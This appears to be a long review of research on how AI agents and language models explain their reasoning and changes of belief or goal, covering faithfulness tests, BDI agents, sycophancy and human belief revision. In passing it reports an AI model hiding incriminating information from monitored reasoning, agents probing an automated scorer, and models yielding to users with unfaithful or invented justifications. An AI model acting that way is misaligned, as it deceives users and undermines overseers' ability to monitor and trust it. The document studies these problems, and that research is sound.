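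Okcu and colleagues also tried to measure how well the agent's actions fitted its beliefs and preferences. They estimated its beliefs with probes and its preferences from its moves, then calculated how much value each action lost compared with the best available one. The average loss was 0.467 when the agent had to act without reasoning and 0.268 after it reasoned. The measure is rough, because the estimated preferences predicted only 29.2% of moves in new situations before reasoning and 45.2% after, while guessing among four moves would get 25%. If the measure is right, reasoning brings the agent's actions closer to its beliefs but leaves a sizeable gap.

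### Reasoning text that people cannot read

Faithful reasoning text is of little use to a reader who can't follow it. Training that rewards brevity can make the text unreadable. In *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026), a model trained this way began to write in "telegraphic" fragments such as "cosine even, sine odd". A later phase of training for accuracy largely restored ordinary language, so at least this form of unreadability is reversible.

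According to *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026), a model's reasoning can read smoothly from step to step and still skip something that only a strong model could fill in. Earlier researchers have defined legibility inconsistently, and some used an AI judge in place of human readers. Such a judge may overlook gaps that would stop a person. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), human readers rated raw text from DeepSeek-R1 as less comprehensible than summaries of the same text or explanations written afterwards. Showing people a summary may therefore make the reasons easier to understand, but it adds another step at which the stated reasons can depart from the ones the model acted on.

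Investigators already use reasoning text to work out why agents did something. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), researchers studied about 1,300 transcripts from a security incident and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how an automated scorer worked. The researchers had to rely on AI agents for much of the reading, though these were often unreliable, and were themselves sometimes unsure what a passage of reasoning meant.

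Such work may become harder. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, because the newer model can control its reasoning text better and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

### Explanations that predict behaviour

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) defend self-explanations, proposing that a faithful one should help an observer predict how the model will behave in similar cases. They criticize hint tests for depending on models being easy to fool. As models improve, hints will change fewer answers, leaving the tests less to measure. In Young's study, hints still changed between 20% and 45% of answers on average, but Mayne and colleagues were mainly concerned with the most advanced models.

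Their own test begins with a question such as whether a patient has heart disease, given the patient's age, type of chest pain and other details. The model under study answers and explains its answer. A second model, the *predictor*, then sees another patient who differs in at most two details and predicts what the first model will answer. It does this once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the *normalised simulatability gain* (NSG):

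NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.80, the gain is 0.10 out of a possible 0.30, so the NSG is 0.33. The explanations have removed a third of the errors. An NSG of 1 means that explanations make prediction perfect, 0 means that they don't help, and a negative score means that they mislead the predictor.

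Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven existing datasets. The datasets cover topics such as disease, income, employees leaving their jobs, and moral dilemmas. Every model's explanations improved prediction, with NSGs from 11.0% to 36.5%. The results were similar when predictors saw the reasoning text instead of the explanation meant for users. The average gain across models was highest for questions about diabetes (42.8%) and lowest for moral dilemmas (6.0%).

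All five predictors were language models, so these figures show how much a program can learn from an explanation. Tests on people are needed to find out whether they learn as much.

The explanations might help only because any sensible explanation of the answer would. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each model's explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the models' own explanations had an NSG of 35.9%, compared with 31.7% for the substitutes. The other families showed smaller advantages, down to 1.7 percentage points for Google's Gemma 3. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. The Gemma 3 result is useful evidence because that model writes no separate reasoning text that it could consult.

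The advantage is consistent but small, since an outsider who knew only the question and the answer could also provide around nine-tenths of the benefit. The remaining tenth need not come from introspection. A model's explanation and its later answers come from the same network, so a tendency to weigh age heavily, for instance, could affect both even if the model had observed nothing about itself.

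The study also found explanations that misled every predictor. Among the ten models with reported figures, this happened in 5.8% to 15.1% of cases, most often with the smallest models. In one moral dilemma, a self-driving car could continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, again killing the men. People can understand the principle, and many would accept it as a reason, but it can't be what decided both cases. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

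The wider results mostly don't support the idea that models hide their bias, although such examples suggest it. On the income questions, misleading explanations became more common when the two people differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in race, sex or age. Mayne and colleagues think that models mainly have trouble describing how they use the details that matter most to the task.

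### Do the tests suit language models?

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, a position paper, call self-explanations "highly plausible, questionably faithful". They argue that a model has no access to the process that produces its answers, and that asking for an explanation may change the answer it is supposed to explain. They add that models tend to agree with users, a tendency that can also make them reverse an answer when challenged, and that this can produce coherent but misleading reasons. But they don't think current tests can settle how faithful the explanations are, because many of these tests make three assumptions that don't hold for language models:

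- *Two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way.* Even a single model can give different answers and explanations when someone runs it twice on the same input.
- *A model decides similar cases alike only if its reasoning is similar.* With language models, a change in spacing or punctuation can alter the answer, so cases that look the same to a person may not be the same to the model.
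- *Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently.* Testers therefore delete the words that an explanation cites and see whether the answer changes. But a language model may keep calling a review positive after they have removed every word that expressed an opinion, because it can fall back on what it learned in training.

The third objection is the least convincing. If removing the words an explanation cites doesn't change the answer, the model probably didn't need them, and Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge that an unchanged answer can be evidence of an unfaithful explanation. The first two objections are more serious for hint tests, where a changed answer may have nothing to do with the hint.

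They affect the study by Mayne and colleagues less. Its questions came from real data and differed in substantive details, such as a patient's age, rather than in punctuation. The researchers also ran two models repeatedly to estimate how much randomness limited their scores. A perfect predictor could have reached an NSG of 77.8% for one and 91.0% for the other, but the explanations achieved only about 35% for each. Randomness therefore explains less than half of the shortfall in these models.

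Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to also ask whether an explanation is *actionable*, meaning that it helps people make better decisions. A doctor, for example, could assess a model's explanation as an argument, without assuming that it describes how the model reached its answer. This works when the doctor can check the argument against the patient's records. It doesn't help someone who wants to know why an agent acted, and Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves say that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

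### Prediction or process

Both sides use the word "faithful", but they apply different standards. Mayne and colleagues ask whether an explanation helps to predict behaviour, and the sceptics ask whether it matches the process that produced the action. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) rejects the second standard. It argues that someone who asks "why did you say that?" usually wants reasons that would make sense of the answer if they were true, and that people can't observe the workings of their own brains either. But such reasons can make sense without being faithful, as the explanations for the missing Einstein show.

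The two standards can also disagree about the same explanation. Suppose a model uses only seniority to predict which employees will leave, but says it uses pay. If senior employees are always paid more, people can use the explanation to predict the model's answers very well, even though it is false. Suppose another model picks an answer at random and says so. Its explanation is faithful but doesn't help anyone predict the next answer, so its NSG would be zero.

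Choosing better cases can reduce the first problem, since including a few senior employees with low pay would expose the false explanation. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites a remark by Parcalabescu and Frank that existing tests of faithfulness can be seen as measuring whether a model's outputs are consistent, not how the model works inside. This applies equally to hint tests and NSG. The tests are still useful, because an explanation that fails them has at least left something out or failed to carry over to a similar case.

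The commander's choice of standard depends on the decision at hand. To decide whether to send the robot on another mission, the commander mainly needs to predict when it will abandon a goal, and an explanation with a high NSG would help. To find out why the robot left the depot this time, an investigator could rerun the decision with one thing changed, as Johnson's Debrief did for the simulated pilot. If the model still abandons the depot when its input shows the bridge intact, the fallen bridge was not needed for the decision. Because the model's choices vary from run to run, the investigator would have to repeat both versions many times and compare how often the robot leaves.

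## Explaining a change of belief, goal or intention

Rerunning the robot's decision with the bridge intact would help to show whether the fallen bridge made it leave the depot. But the commander also wants to know why the robot gave up a goal it had accepted. An agent can answer "why did you do X?" from the beliefs and goals it had when it acted. "Why did you change your mind?" concerns two moments and what happened between them, so a full answer has four parts:

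1. what the agent believed, wanted or intended before
2. what has happened since
3. why this outweighed the earlier commitment
4. what replaced it

The robot could answer, "I was going to watch the depot. I found the only bridge was down. I can't reach the depot any other way, so I'm watching the near road instead." If it didn't say it had no other route, the commander couldn't tell whether the fallen bridge had made the goal impossible or only inconvenient. Langley and colleagues already require agents to explain how they departed from a plan, but an agent can also change its plan while keeping its goal, or change a belief before it has any plan.

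### An abandoned lane change

Montese describes a self-driving car that is moving into the next lane when another vehicle suddenly merges from the left. The car brakes hard and stops, though it could have slowed down smoothly, or kept its speed and expected the other driver to give way. Her existing method, which uses policy graphs, can explain that the car stopped because it had a high intention to avoid collisions and stopping served it. This explanation doesn't mention the lane change, so a passenger wouldn't learn that the car had abandoned it.

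Montese sketches a fuller answer to show what her work in progress aims for. No system has produced it yet. It covers all four parts, but a passenger could still ask about three of them:

| Part of the answer | What the car reports | What a passenger might still ask |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier attitude | It intended to change lanes and stay safe, and believed it could do both | Why did it want the other lane? |
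| What happened | It detected a nearby vehicle | |
| Why this outweighed the commitment | It put safety above changing lanes | Why did that take an emergency stop? |
| Replacement | It stopped | Will it try again? |

The claim that the car "prioritised safety" is also ambiguous. The car may have ranked safety above lane changes all along and changed only its belief that it could change lanes safely. Or it may have changed its ranking when it saw the other vehicle. The second should worry the passenger more, because a car that revises its priorities on the road might put safety lower next time.

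Montese plans to map which of an agent's intentions conflict, which help each other, and which are independent. Such a map could show that a car's intentions to change lanes and to stay safe conflicted once another vehicle appeared. It would be harder to show from the car's behaviour that its priorities hadn't changed, because two cars with different priorities may drive identically until their goals conflict.

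### When to drop a goal

Bell (1995), in *Changing attitudes*, holds that rational agents keep their attitudes unless they have a reason to change them. Bell's theory includes this principle as *persistence rules*, and further theories supply the reasons for change. An agent that works this way can explain why it still has a goal by giving its original reason and adding that nothing has overturned it. It needs a new reason only when it has to explain a change.

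The persistence rule doesn't specify what counts as a good enough reason. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque proposed a strict standard for goals in 1990. As Amos-Binks and Young summarise it in *Plan-Based Intention Revision*, an agent with a *persistent goal* g, written P-GOAL(g), drops g only after achieving it or coming to believe it is unachievable. The commander's robot meets this standard because it believes it can't reach the depot.

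The lane change is less clear, because the same braking could mean that the car postponed its goal or dropped it, depending on how the programmer wrote the goal. If the goal was to change lanes at some point on the journey, the car could still do so after the other vehicle had passed, so under the rule it would keep the goal and wait. If the goal was to change lanes safely at that moment, the other vehicle made it unachievable.

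Amos-Binks and Young apply the standard to characters in computer-generated stories. Characters in earlier story programs either could justify each goal by an unbroken chain of causes or dropped their goal at the first complication. In the new model, a character reconsiders a goal when an event undoes something that a later step in its plan needs. It drops the goal only if no plan starting from its current beliefs would achieve it, and then adopts a goal it can achieve.

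A follow-up paper by Amos-Binks, Dannenhauer and Aha, *Computational Models of Rebel Agent Behavior for Interactive Narrative*, gives the example of an inmate called Smith who wants a trial to prove his innocence. He helps the warden embezzle money, and the warden is supposed to approve the trial in return. The warden refuses, and Smith drops his goal because no plan can now achieve it. In one version of the story he takes revenge by planting errors in the warden's accounts, and in another he seeks justice by reporting the warden to the tax authorities.

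The refusal explains why Smith gave up on a trial equally well in both versions, so it can't by itself explain why he chose revenge over justice. An agent that drops one goal needs a separate reason for choosing the next. Similarly, the commander might accept that the robot couldn't reach the depot but still ask why it watched the road instead of returning for new orders.

### When to reconsider

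An agent can't re-examine all its goals every time it sees something new. Amos-Binks and colleagues discuss a 2007 theory by van der Hoek, Jamroga and Wooldridge that formalises intention revision in a logic of time. In this theory, the agent updates its beliefs and then decides whether to reconsider its intentions. Reconsidering takes much more effort than observing, so a new observation isn't enough by itself to make the agent reconsider. Discovering that a goal it once thought impossible has become possible isn't enough either. According to Amos-Binks and colleagues, the theory doesn't otherwise specify when the agent should reconsider. In Bratman's account of planning agents, a component called the *filter override* determines this by picking out the options important enough to reopen a settled question.

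This matters for explanation because an agent may keep an intention after weighing new information, or because it never reconsidered. Suppose the robot's camera showed the fallen bridge an hour before the robot turned back. If the commander asks why it took so long, the faithful answer may be that nothing triggered a review until the robot reached the river. An agent can give this answer only if it records when it reconsidered its beliefs and intentions, as well as what they were.

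### Small and large changes of belief and desire

A change of mind can also be more or less thorough. Lorini (2021), in *A Qualitative Theory of Cognitive Attitudes and their Change*, describes an agent's attitudes with two rankings of the possible states of the world. The expression w ⪯<sub>P</sub> v means that the agent finds state v at least as plausible as state w, and w ⪯<sub>D</sub> v means that it finds v at least as desirable. The agent believes a statement φ if φ is true in all the states it finds most plausible. Lorini then defines two ways to revise each ranking:

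| | Conservative revision by φ | Radical revision by φ |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Moves the most plausible states where φ is true to the top, and otherwise keeps the old order | Makes every state where φ is true more plausible than every state where it is false |
| Desire | Moves the least desirable states where φ is false to the bottom, and otherwise keeps the old order | Makes every state where φ is true more desirable than every state where it is false |

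In Lorini's example, two self-driving vehicles meet at a crossroads. A vehicle that stops loses time, and if both go, they collide and both lose time. Suppose the first vehicle most wants to go first and least wants a collision. It then learns that the second vehicle is an ambulance carrying a patient, and it comes to want the ambulance to lose no time. The ambulance loses no time only if the first vehicle stops and the ambulance goes. Radical revision puts this outcome at the top of the first vehicle's ranking of outcomes, so the vehicle now wants to give way.

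Conservative revision would change nothing here, because the least desirable outcome in which the ambulance loses time is the collision, which is already ranked last. The vehicle would still prefer to go first. If it gives way and explains only that it learned about the ambulance, it leaves out how strongly this changed its desires, which determined its decision.

The same is true of beliefs. If someone tells the commander's robot that the bridge is down, it will believe this after either kind of revision. A conservative revision promotes only the likeliest ways for the bridge to be down, so if the robot later rules those out, its old ranking may lead it to believe that the bridge is standing after all. After a radical revision, it would go on believing that the bridge is down as long as there was any way left for that to be true. "Someone told me" is a true answer in both cases, but the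 commander would need to know more to predict what could change the robot's mind back.

Lorini treats plausibility and desirability as independent, so his agents never believe something because they want it to be true. He presents this as a standard for ideal agents, not a description of people.

### Recording the arguments for a change

An agent can explain any of these changes later only if it has the kind of record that Langley and colleagues require. *Goal Reasoning and Explanations Generation in BDI-extended Agents*, by Morveli-Espinoza, Nieves and colleagues, builds this record into how a BDI agent handles its goals. A goal is first *active* (roughly a desire), then *pursuable*, then *chosen* and finally *executive* (an intention), rather than moving from desire to intention in a single step.

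At each stage, the agent constructs arguments for and against moving a goal forward. An argument consists of a set of beliefs and the conclusion they support, and arguments can attack each other. The agent works out which arguments it can accept together without contradiction, and these determine which goals advance. It then saves the arguments and the attacks between them so it can later explain how each goal reached its current status.

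In the paper's example, a rescue agent has two possible goals for a man it calls man_32, to take him to hospital or to send him to a shelter. A user can ask WHY(g2, ac), meaning "why did the goal of taking him to hospital become active?" The agent can give a *partial* explanation, which uses only a set of accepted arguments, or a *complete* one, which uses all the arguments and the attacks between them. If the agent accepted an argument that he was badly hurt and rejected one that he could walk, the partial explanation would mention only the injury. That might be enough for a paramedic, but someone who had expected him at the shelter would want to know why the agent rejected the other argument.

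The model also specifies what can set a goal back or cancel it. The agent may deactivate the goal, find it impossible, find that it conflicts with another goal or is no longer preferred, or reach a maximum number of reasoning cycles. This is more permissive than Cohen and Levesque's standard and fits the lane change better, because the car can give up a goal that conflicts with a more important one. An agent that dropped the goal of rescuing someone because it had reached the cycle limit could truthfully say so, but few listeners would find that reasonable.

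Morveli-Espinoza and colleagues prove that every change of status has a supporting argument. They describe the explanations as very understandable but report no test of this with people.

### Refusing or replacing an order

Agents that give up goals people assigned to them have more to explain, since the listener may feel the decision wasn't the agent's to make. Dannenhauer, Floyd and colleagues, in *Explaining Rebel Behavior in Goal Reasoning Agents*, call such agents rebels and give several good reasons to rebel. The agent may see a danger that the person can't, or have conflicting orders from two teammates. It may not have enough battery left to do the task, or the task may be unsafe, unethical or outside the limits of the mission.

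Their main example is a delivery drone whose operator can't see the area it is flying over. In one scenario, the drone comes across a serious car crash on its way to deliver a package. It abandons the delivery, flies the injured driver to hospital and returns home. The operator then asks three questions:

- Was the drone pursuing another goal? It answers that it formed a new goal to help a crash victim.
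- Why did it help the victim instead of completing the delivery? It is programmed to prevent loss of life, and the injuries looked serious.
- Why didn't it complete the delivery afterwards? Carrying the victim used so much fuel that it couldn't find a workable plan.

Together these answers cover the four parts of a change of mind, but the operator has to ask the right questions to get them. The last answer also shows that the drone gave up the delivery in two steps, first putting it aside for something more important and later finding it impossible. An agent that reported only the lack of fuel would explain the outcome accurately but omit the decision that caused it.

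In another scenario, the drone keeps its goal but seems to have changed it. The operator knows that it avoids flying over water. A fire blocks its usual way round the lake, so it turns back and goes round the other side. This uses so much fuel that it has to fly home over the water. On a map, the drone would seem to have picked up a second package near the fire. It explains that it was low on fuel and that its desire to get home "outweighed my preference to avoid flying over water". An agent that can change its goals therefore also needs to be able to explain that it hasn't changed them, because its operator may otherwise mistake every detour for disobedience.

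These dialogues are illustrations, and Dannenhauer and colleagues call the explanation of goal changes an open problem. They expect an agent to need a record of its decisions that it can follow backwards. If someone asks why it formed a new goal, the agent might go back to the obstacle it had inferred, then to the failure of the seventh action in its plan, and then to its reason for choosing that plan. Fox, Long and Magazzeni had already raised questions about replanning in 2017. Dannenhauer and colleagues leave open whether questions about an agent's goals differ from the questions already covered by research on explaining plans.

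### How people revise their beliefs

Whether a listener finds an agent's change of mind reasonable depends partly on how people change their own minds. Many formal theories of belief revision follow a *principle of minimalism*, under which someone who learns something that contradicts their beliefs should change those beliefs as little as possible. Vasileiou and Yeoh (2024) argue in *Human-Aware Belief Revision* that people first look for an explanation of the contradiction, and may then change their beliefs more than they need to.

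In their example, Alice believes that worried people have insomnia and that Charlie and Diana are both worried. Bob tells her that Charlie doesn't have insomnia. She could restore consistency by deciding that Charlie isn't worried. But if Bob explains that Charlie has a way of coping with worry, she may doubt the general rule instead. That would also give her less reason to think that Diana has insomnia, although Bob said nothing about Diana.

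*How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which people worked through everyday problems where a new fact contradicted what a general rule and a known fact implied. In the first experiment, 62 people explained the contradictions themselves. Of the explanations that the researchers could classify, 83% implied changing a rule and the rest implied changing a fact. In the second, 60 people received an explanation, supposedly from a trustworthy source, and described how they would revise the statements. Of the revisions that could be classified, 86% changed a rule or several statements at once.

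These experiments show which beliefs people prefer to give up, but they don't show that people give up more than they have to. The researchers call these revisions non-minimal because a rule carries more information than a single fact. But dropping one rule restores consistency just as well as dropping one fact, and they acknowledge that the two are equally acceptable under a standard theory of revision.

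The third experiment measures this more directly. The researchers replaced each general rule with four statements about specific cases, gave another 60 people an explanation, and counted how many statements they discarded or altered. The three types of problem differed in complexity:

| Type of problem | Changes needed | Average changes made | Revisions with more changes than needed |
|---|---|---|---|
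| One rule | 1 | 2.14 | 72% |
| Two rules, one contradicted | 1 | 2.87 | 65% |
| Two rules, both contradicted | At most 2 | 3.81 | 64% |

People clearly changed more than logic required, but the figures may exaggerate how much. Suppose there are four statements of the form "If Anna is worried, she can't concentrate", each about a different person. Someone who learns that coping strategies help people concentrate has a good reason to qualify all four. The researchers would count four changes, although the person has changed their mind about only one thing. The experiment also had no group that received the contradiction without an explanation, so it can't show how many of the extra changes the explanation caused.

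These findings are a problem for agents that report only the smallest change. In model reconciliation, the robot tells the commander about the rubble in two corridors and assumes that the rest of the commander's map stays the same. A real commander might conclude that the whole map is out of date, and then doubt that the pump room is passable. The robot would then be wrong about what the commander believes, and its next explanation might not address that doubt. It could reduce this risk by adding that it had checked the pump room.

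An agent that changes its mind faces a similar problem. If the self-driving car reports only that it no longer believes the lane is clear, the passenger may wonder whether it has also lost confidence in its sensors. A short account of what the car still believes could prevent this. But the experiments tested how people revise their own beliefs about everyday matters, not whether they find an agent's change of mind more reasonable when the agent reports a broader revision.

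Few studies seem to have tested on people how well agents explain a change of mind. Amos-Binks and Young proposed a test but reported no results. Readers would see a story in which a character changes goals, then rate answers to questions about it on a four-point scale. They should give a high rating to the answer that the character adopted the new goal because an event made the old one impossible. They should give a low rating to the answer that the character adopted the new goal because of the old one. A high rating there would mean they had mistaken the new goal for a step towards the old one. The 2019 follow-up on betrayal, revenge and justice also only proposed an evaluation. Even the expected ratings would show only that readers could follow the change, not which of the four parts they need or whether they think the change was justified.

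### Language models that give way to objections

Language models readily change their answers. Researchers have studied this at length, usually as a form of *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with the user. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes an experiment by Laban and colleagues in which asking "Are you sure?" made models change their answers and lowered their accuracy. By Bell's principle, the question alone gives the model no reason to change its answer. The question could prompt the model to check its work and find a mistake, but the mistake would then be the reason for the change.

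*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes *unsupported yielding*, in which a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects without offering new information, from *rational updating*, in which it corrects a wrong answer after receiving relevant evidence. According to the paper, efforts to suppress unsupported yielding can also weaken rational updating.

To measure how an objection affects a model's answer, researchers have to compare it with asking again without objecting. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, did this with 11 recent models and about 760,000 short exchanges. Each exchange contained a question, an answer, a comment from the user and a request to answer again. It was paired with an otherwise identical exchange that left out the comment. The effect of the comment is the difference between the two in how often the model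 changed its answer. Even when nobody had objected, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer 26% of the time on some arithmetic problems.

One set of questions asked whether the behaviour in 240 short moral stories was wrong or acceptable. Some comments stated the opposite opinion, and others challenged the answer without offering another. The two kinds of comment moved different models. These figures show how many percentage points each comment added to the rate of changed answers:

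| Model | Fairly confident opposite opinion | Mild challenge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

*Not One Belief* separated the effect of a user's objection from that of the alternative answer offered with it, using short factual questions, and found that the alternative accounted for almost all of the effect on the model's answers. A model that explains "I reconsidered because you disagreed" may therefore be wrong about why it changed its answer, even though it acknowledges the user's influence.

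Uncertainty explains part of the effect. Across ten of the models, the opposite opinion had an average effect about 40 points larger on questions where a model's repeated answers were split than on those where it always gave the same answer. For Claude Sonnet 5, the effect was 91.7 points on its ten most uncertain questions. If a model was undecided about a moral question and the user's opinion settled its answer, it could say so, and many listeners would find that reasonable. But Claude Sonnet 5 also changed 17.5 points more often on questions where all 21 of its earlier answers had agreed. Claude Opus 5's answers didn't shift at any level of uncertainty.

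A model's reasons for its first answer do little to stop an opposing opinion from changing that answer. Huang and Zhang inserted a first answer that was either a bare verdict or the same verdict with a rationale the model had written, and measured the effect of an opposing opinion. The rationale reduced that effect by only 3.1 points on average across nine models, and by 6.3 points in the five models the opinion affected most. Text of the same length with claims of careful thought but no argument provided much of the same protection. These models often abandon a verdict whether or not it came with an argument, whereas a person who gives up a position usually has to explain what was wrong with their earlier argument.

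On arithmetic, where answers are either right or wrong, the models differed in how they changed their answers. One reworked the problem under pressure and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any work. Only the first produced anything that could serve as a reason for the change. But written work doesn't guarantee a correct answer, since a derivation that the researchers inserted could lead a model to keep a wrong answer as well as a right one.

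### Does the stated reason account for the reversal?

When a model does write out its reasoning, the text may hide the user's influence. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave six older models questions with and without a suggested wrong answer. Reasoning first usually made the models less likely to accept the suggestion. OpenAI's o3-mini, on questions it had answered correctly without a suggestion, accepted the user's wrong answer 5.5% of the time when it answered directly and 1.3% when it reasoned first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception, and its rate rose from 8.1% to 17.2%.

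When models accepted the user's suggested answer despite reasoning, some of them produced arguments that would support it if they were sound. On factual questions, these arguments contained calculation errors, contradictions or invented facts. On questions of opinion, the models ignored opposing considerations. Such an argument is comprehensible but not reasonable, and it is probably not faithful, because the model didn't make the same argument without the suggestion. In the main test, the suggestion came with the question, so the models had not already given an answer that they could abandon. Feng and colleagues report that reasoning also made models less likely to yield when users challenged an answer.

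*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which studied models that process images as well as text, counts a model as faithful when its reasoning and its answer either both give way to the user or both hold firm. Unfaithfulness was rare by this measure, with an average gap between reasoning and answers of 1.39% in single exchanges and 0.77% over several turns. These results seem more reassuring, but they show only that the reasoning and the answer agree. A model that gave in to the user and then wrote a false argument for the new answer would count as faithful, even if it never mentioned the user.

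A faithful explanation of a change of mind has to identify what outweighed the earlier position. If a model says "You're right, I miscalculated", someone can check that reason by looking for the mistake in the first answer and by rerunning the exchange without the objection, as Huang and Zhang did. If there was no mistake, the stated reason is false. If there was a mistake but the model rarely changes its answer without the objection, then the objection led to the change, though the mistake may still be what justified it. The model should then report both, since a user who hears only about the mistake might assume that the model would have found it alone.

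## Which explanations people prefer and trust

Huang and Zhang could find out why a model changed its answer by rerunning the exchange without the user's objection. Most people who receive an explanation can't do this, so they have only the explanation to help them decide whether the agent's behaviour makes sense and whether to keep relying on it. Researchers therefore have good reason to ask them what they think of it, particularly since developers know too much about their own agents to judge what a stranger will find clear. Surveys are also cheap, because researchers can write several explanations of the same action and have people compare them online without first building a working agent.

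### Scales for quality and trust

In most of these surveys, people read a statement and mark how far they agree with it on a scale of five or seven points. Robert Hoffman and colleagues published sets of such statements in *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), with separate scales for the quality of an explanation and for trust in the system. Winikoff used both in a 2026 survey about robots, with statements such as these:

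| Scale | Sample statements |
|---|---|
| Quality of the explanation | It is satisfying; it has sufficient detail; it seems complete; it tells me how to use the system; it shows me how accurate the system is |
| Trust in the system | I am confident in it; its actions are very predictable; I can count on it to be correct all the time; I am wary of it |

Winikoff found that people's answers to the statements within each scale were consistent with one another. This suggests that the statements on a scale measure the same thing, but not that they measure quality or trust. Some of the quality statements also suit an instruction manual better than an answer to a question. For example, a robot that answers "I do not have a mixer" may have given the exact reason it mixed the batter by hand, but it hasn't told anyone how to use it or how accurate it is.

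Other researchers have written their own questions, such as how useful, natural or believable an explanation is, so scores from different studies are hard to compare.

### Early comparisons of beliefs and goals

The early studies compared explanations that software had drawn from an agent's beliefs and goals. In *Design and Evaluation of Explainable BDI Agents*, Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer (2010) asked 20 trainees which of four types they found most useful for understanding virtual agents in a training exercise. According to Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, the trainees hardly ever chose *link* explanations, which give the next step that an action makes possible, as in "I bought a ticket so that you could take the bus".

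In the pancake study by Broekens and colleagues, which found that the best explanation pattern depended on the type of action, 30 people rated each explanation for naturalness and usefulness. A natural explanation sounded normal and was one that the participant or someone else might give, and a useful one would help the participant learn to make pancakes. This measure of usefulness suits a training program, but someone learning to cook needs to know the next step in the recipe, while a robot's owner may only want to know why it is using a spoon when a mixer is available. The ratings may therefore be a poor guide to what the owner would prefer.

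Age may also affect which explanations people prefer. *Explaining Robot Behaviour* (Kaptein, 2020) describes a 2017 study in which children and adults chose between two explanations of a humanoid robot's actions, one giving the robot's goal and the other a belief about the situation. For example, a robot that sets a child a quiz could say that it wants the child to learn about food (a goal) or that the child hasn't practised for a week (a belief). Adults were significantly more likely than children to prefer the goal, but this doesn't mean that most children preferred the belief. Participants couldn't choose an explanation that gave both.

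People explain a robot's behaviour with emotions as well as beliefs and goals. In another of Kaptein's studies, people watched films of a robot or a human actor coping with a distressing situation and explained the behaviour in their own words. They often mentioned emotions in both cases, and only slightly less often for the robot. A BDI agent has no emotions unless somebody adds them, so if it claimed to be worried, the reason would sound familiar but wouldn't reflect how the agent chose its action. Kaptein's solution is to compute emotions from the agent's beliefs and desires, so that "worried" at least refers to something in the program.

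### Adding valuings

Winikoff and Sidorenko tested whether people want to hear an agent's valuings. Participants imagined having a phone assistant called SAM that can act without instructions. They usually walk or cycle home, but today SAM has bought them a bus ticket, and they press a button to ask why. They then judged five explanations assembled from these parts:

- *Beliefs:* no bicycle was available, but money was.
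- *Valuing:* the bus is quicker than walking, and SAM believes that speed matters most to the user.
- *Link:* SAM had to buy a ticket so that the user could go by bus.
- *Desire:* SAM wanted to allow the user to catch the bus.

Participants rated how believable, acceptable and comprehensible each explanation was, then ranked all five:

| Explanation | Position in the ranking |
|---|---|
| Beliefs and valuing | First |
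| All four parts | Joint second |
| Valuing alone | Joint second |
| Beliefs alone | Joint last |
| Beliefs and desire | Joint last |

Including the valuing multiplied the odds that people would prefer an explanation by about 11. Including beliefs multiplied the odds by 2.3 and including the desire by 1.7, while including the link cut them by about two-thirds. Only one explanation contained the link, and it was also the longest, so people may have disliked its length rather than the link. Winikoff and Sidorenko therefore don't recommend dropping links yet.

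They also conclude that explanations with a single reason, which several earlier researchers had used, are too short. Their evidence is that people preferred the valuing with beliefs to the valuing alone. But the valuing alone did better than two longer explanations, so the choice of reasons seems to matter more than their number.

The scenario probably favoured valuings. SAM's beliefs explain why the user couldn't cycle, but the user could still have walked. Only the valuing explains why SAM chose the bus over walking, so the two explanations without it were incomplete. This supports the rule in Winikoff's algorithm that adds a valuing whenever the agent rejects an available option. It doesn't show that people would want a valuing if the bus had been the only way home. SAM's valuing also concerned what the user cared about, like the reasons Sarah gave students for joining a study group.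 People might be less impressed by a preference that belonged only to the agent.

### Combining goals and beliefs

Most of the studies so far were small, but Kopecka, Such and Luck surveyed 468 people in the United Kingdom about a household robot for *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition in the Usefulness of Robot Explanations*. Each person read descriptions of 28 actions, with one explanation for each. Seven explanations gave a belief, seven gave a goal, seven gave both, and seven only restated the action. For example, when the robot prepared a meal, the belief was that it was close to a usual mealtime. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how useful each explanation was for understanding the action, so each type's total could range from 7 to 49.

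Explanations that gave both a goal and a belief had the highest median score (42), followed by beliefs (38), goals (36) and restatements (20). For 64% of participants, the combined type scored highest or tied for highest. Scores for beliefs and goals didn't differ significantly. Goals did much better here than in the dishwasher survey by Wang and colleagues, probably because this robot acted without being told to, so people might not have already known its goal.

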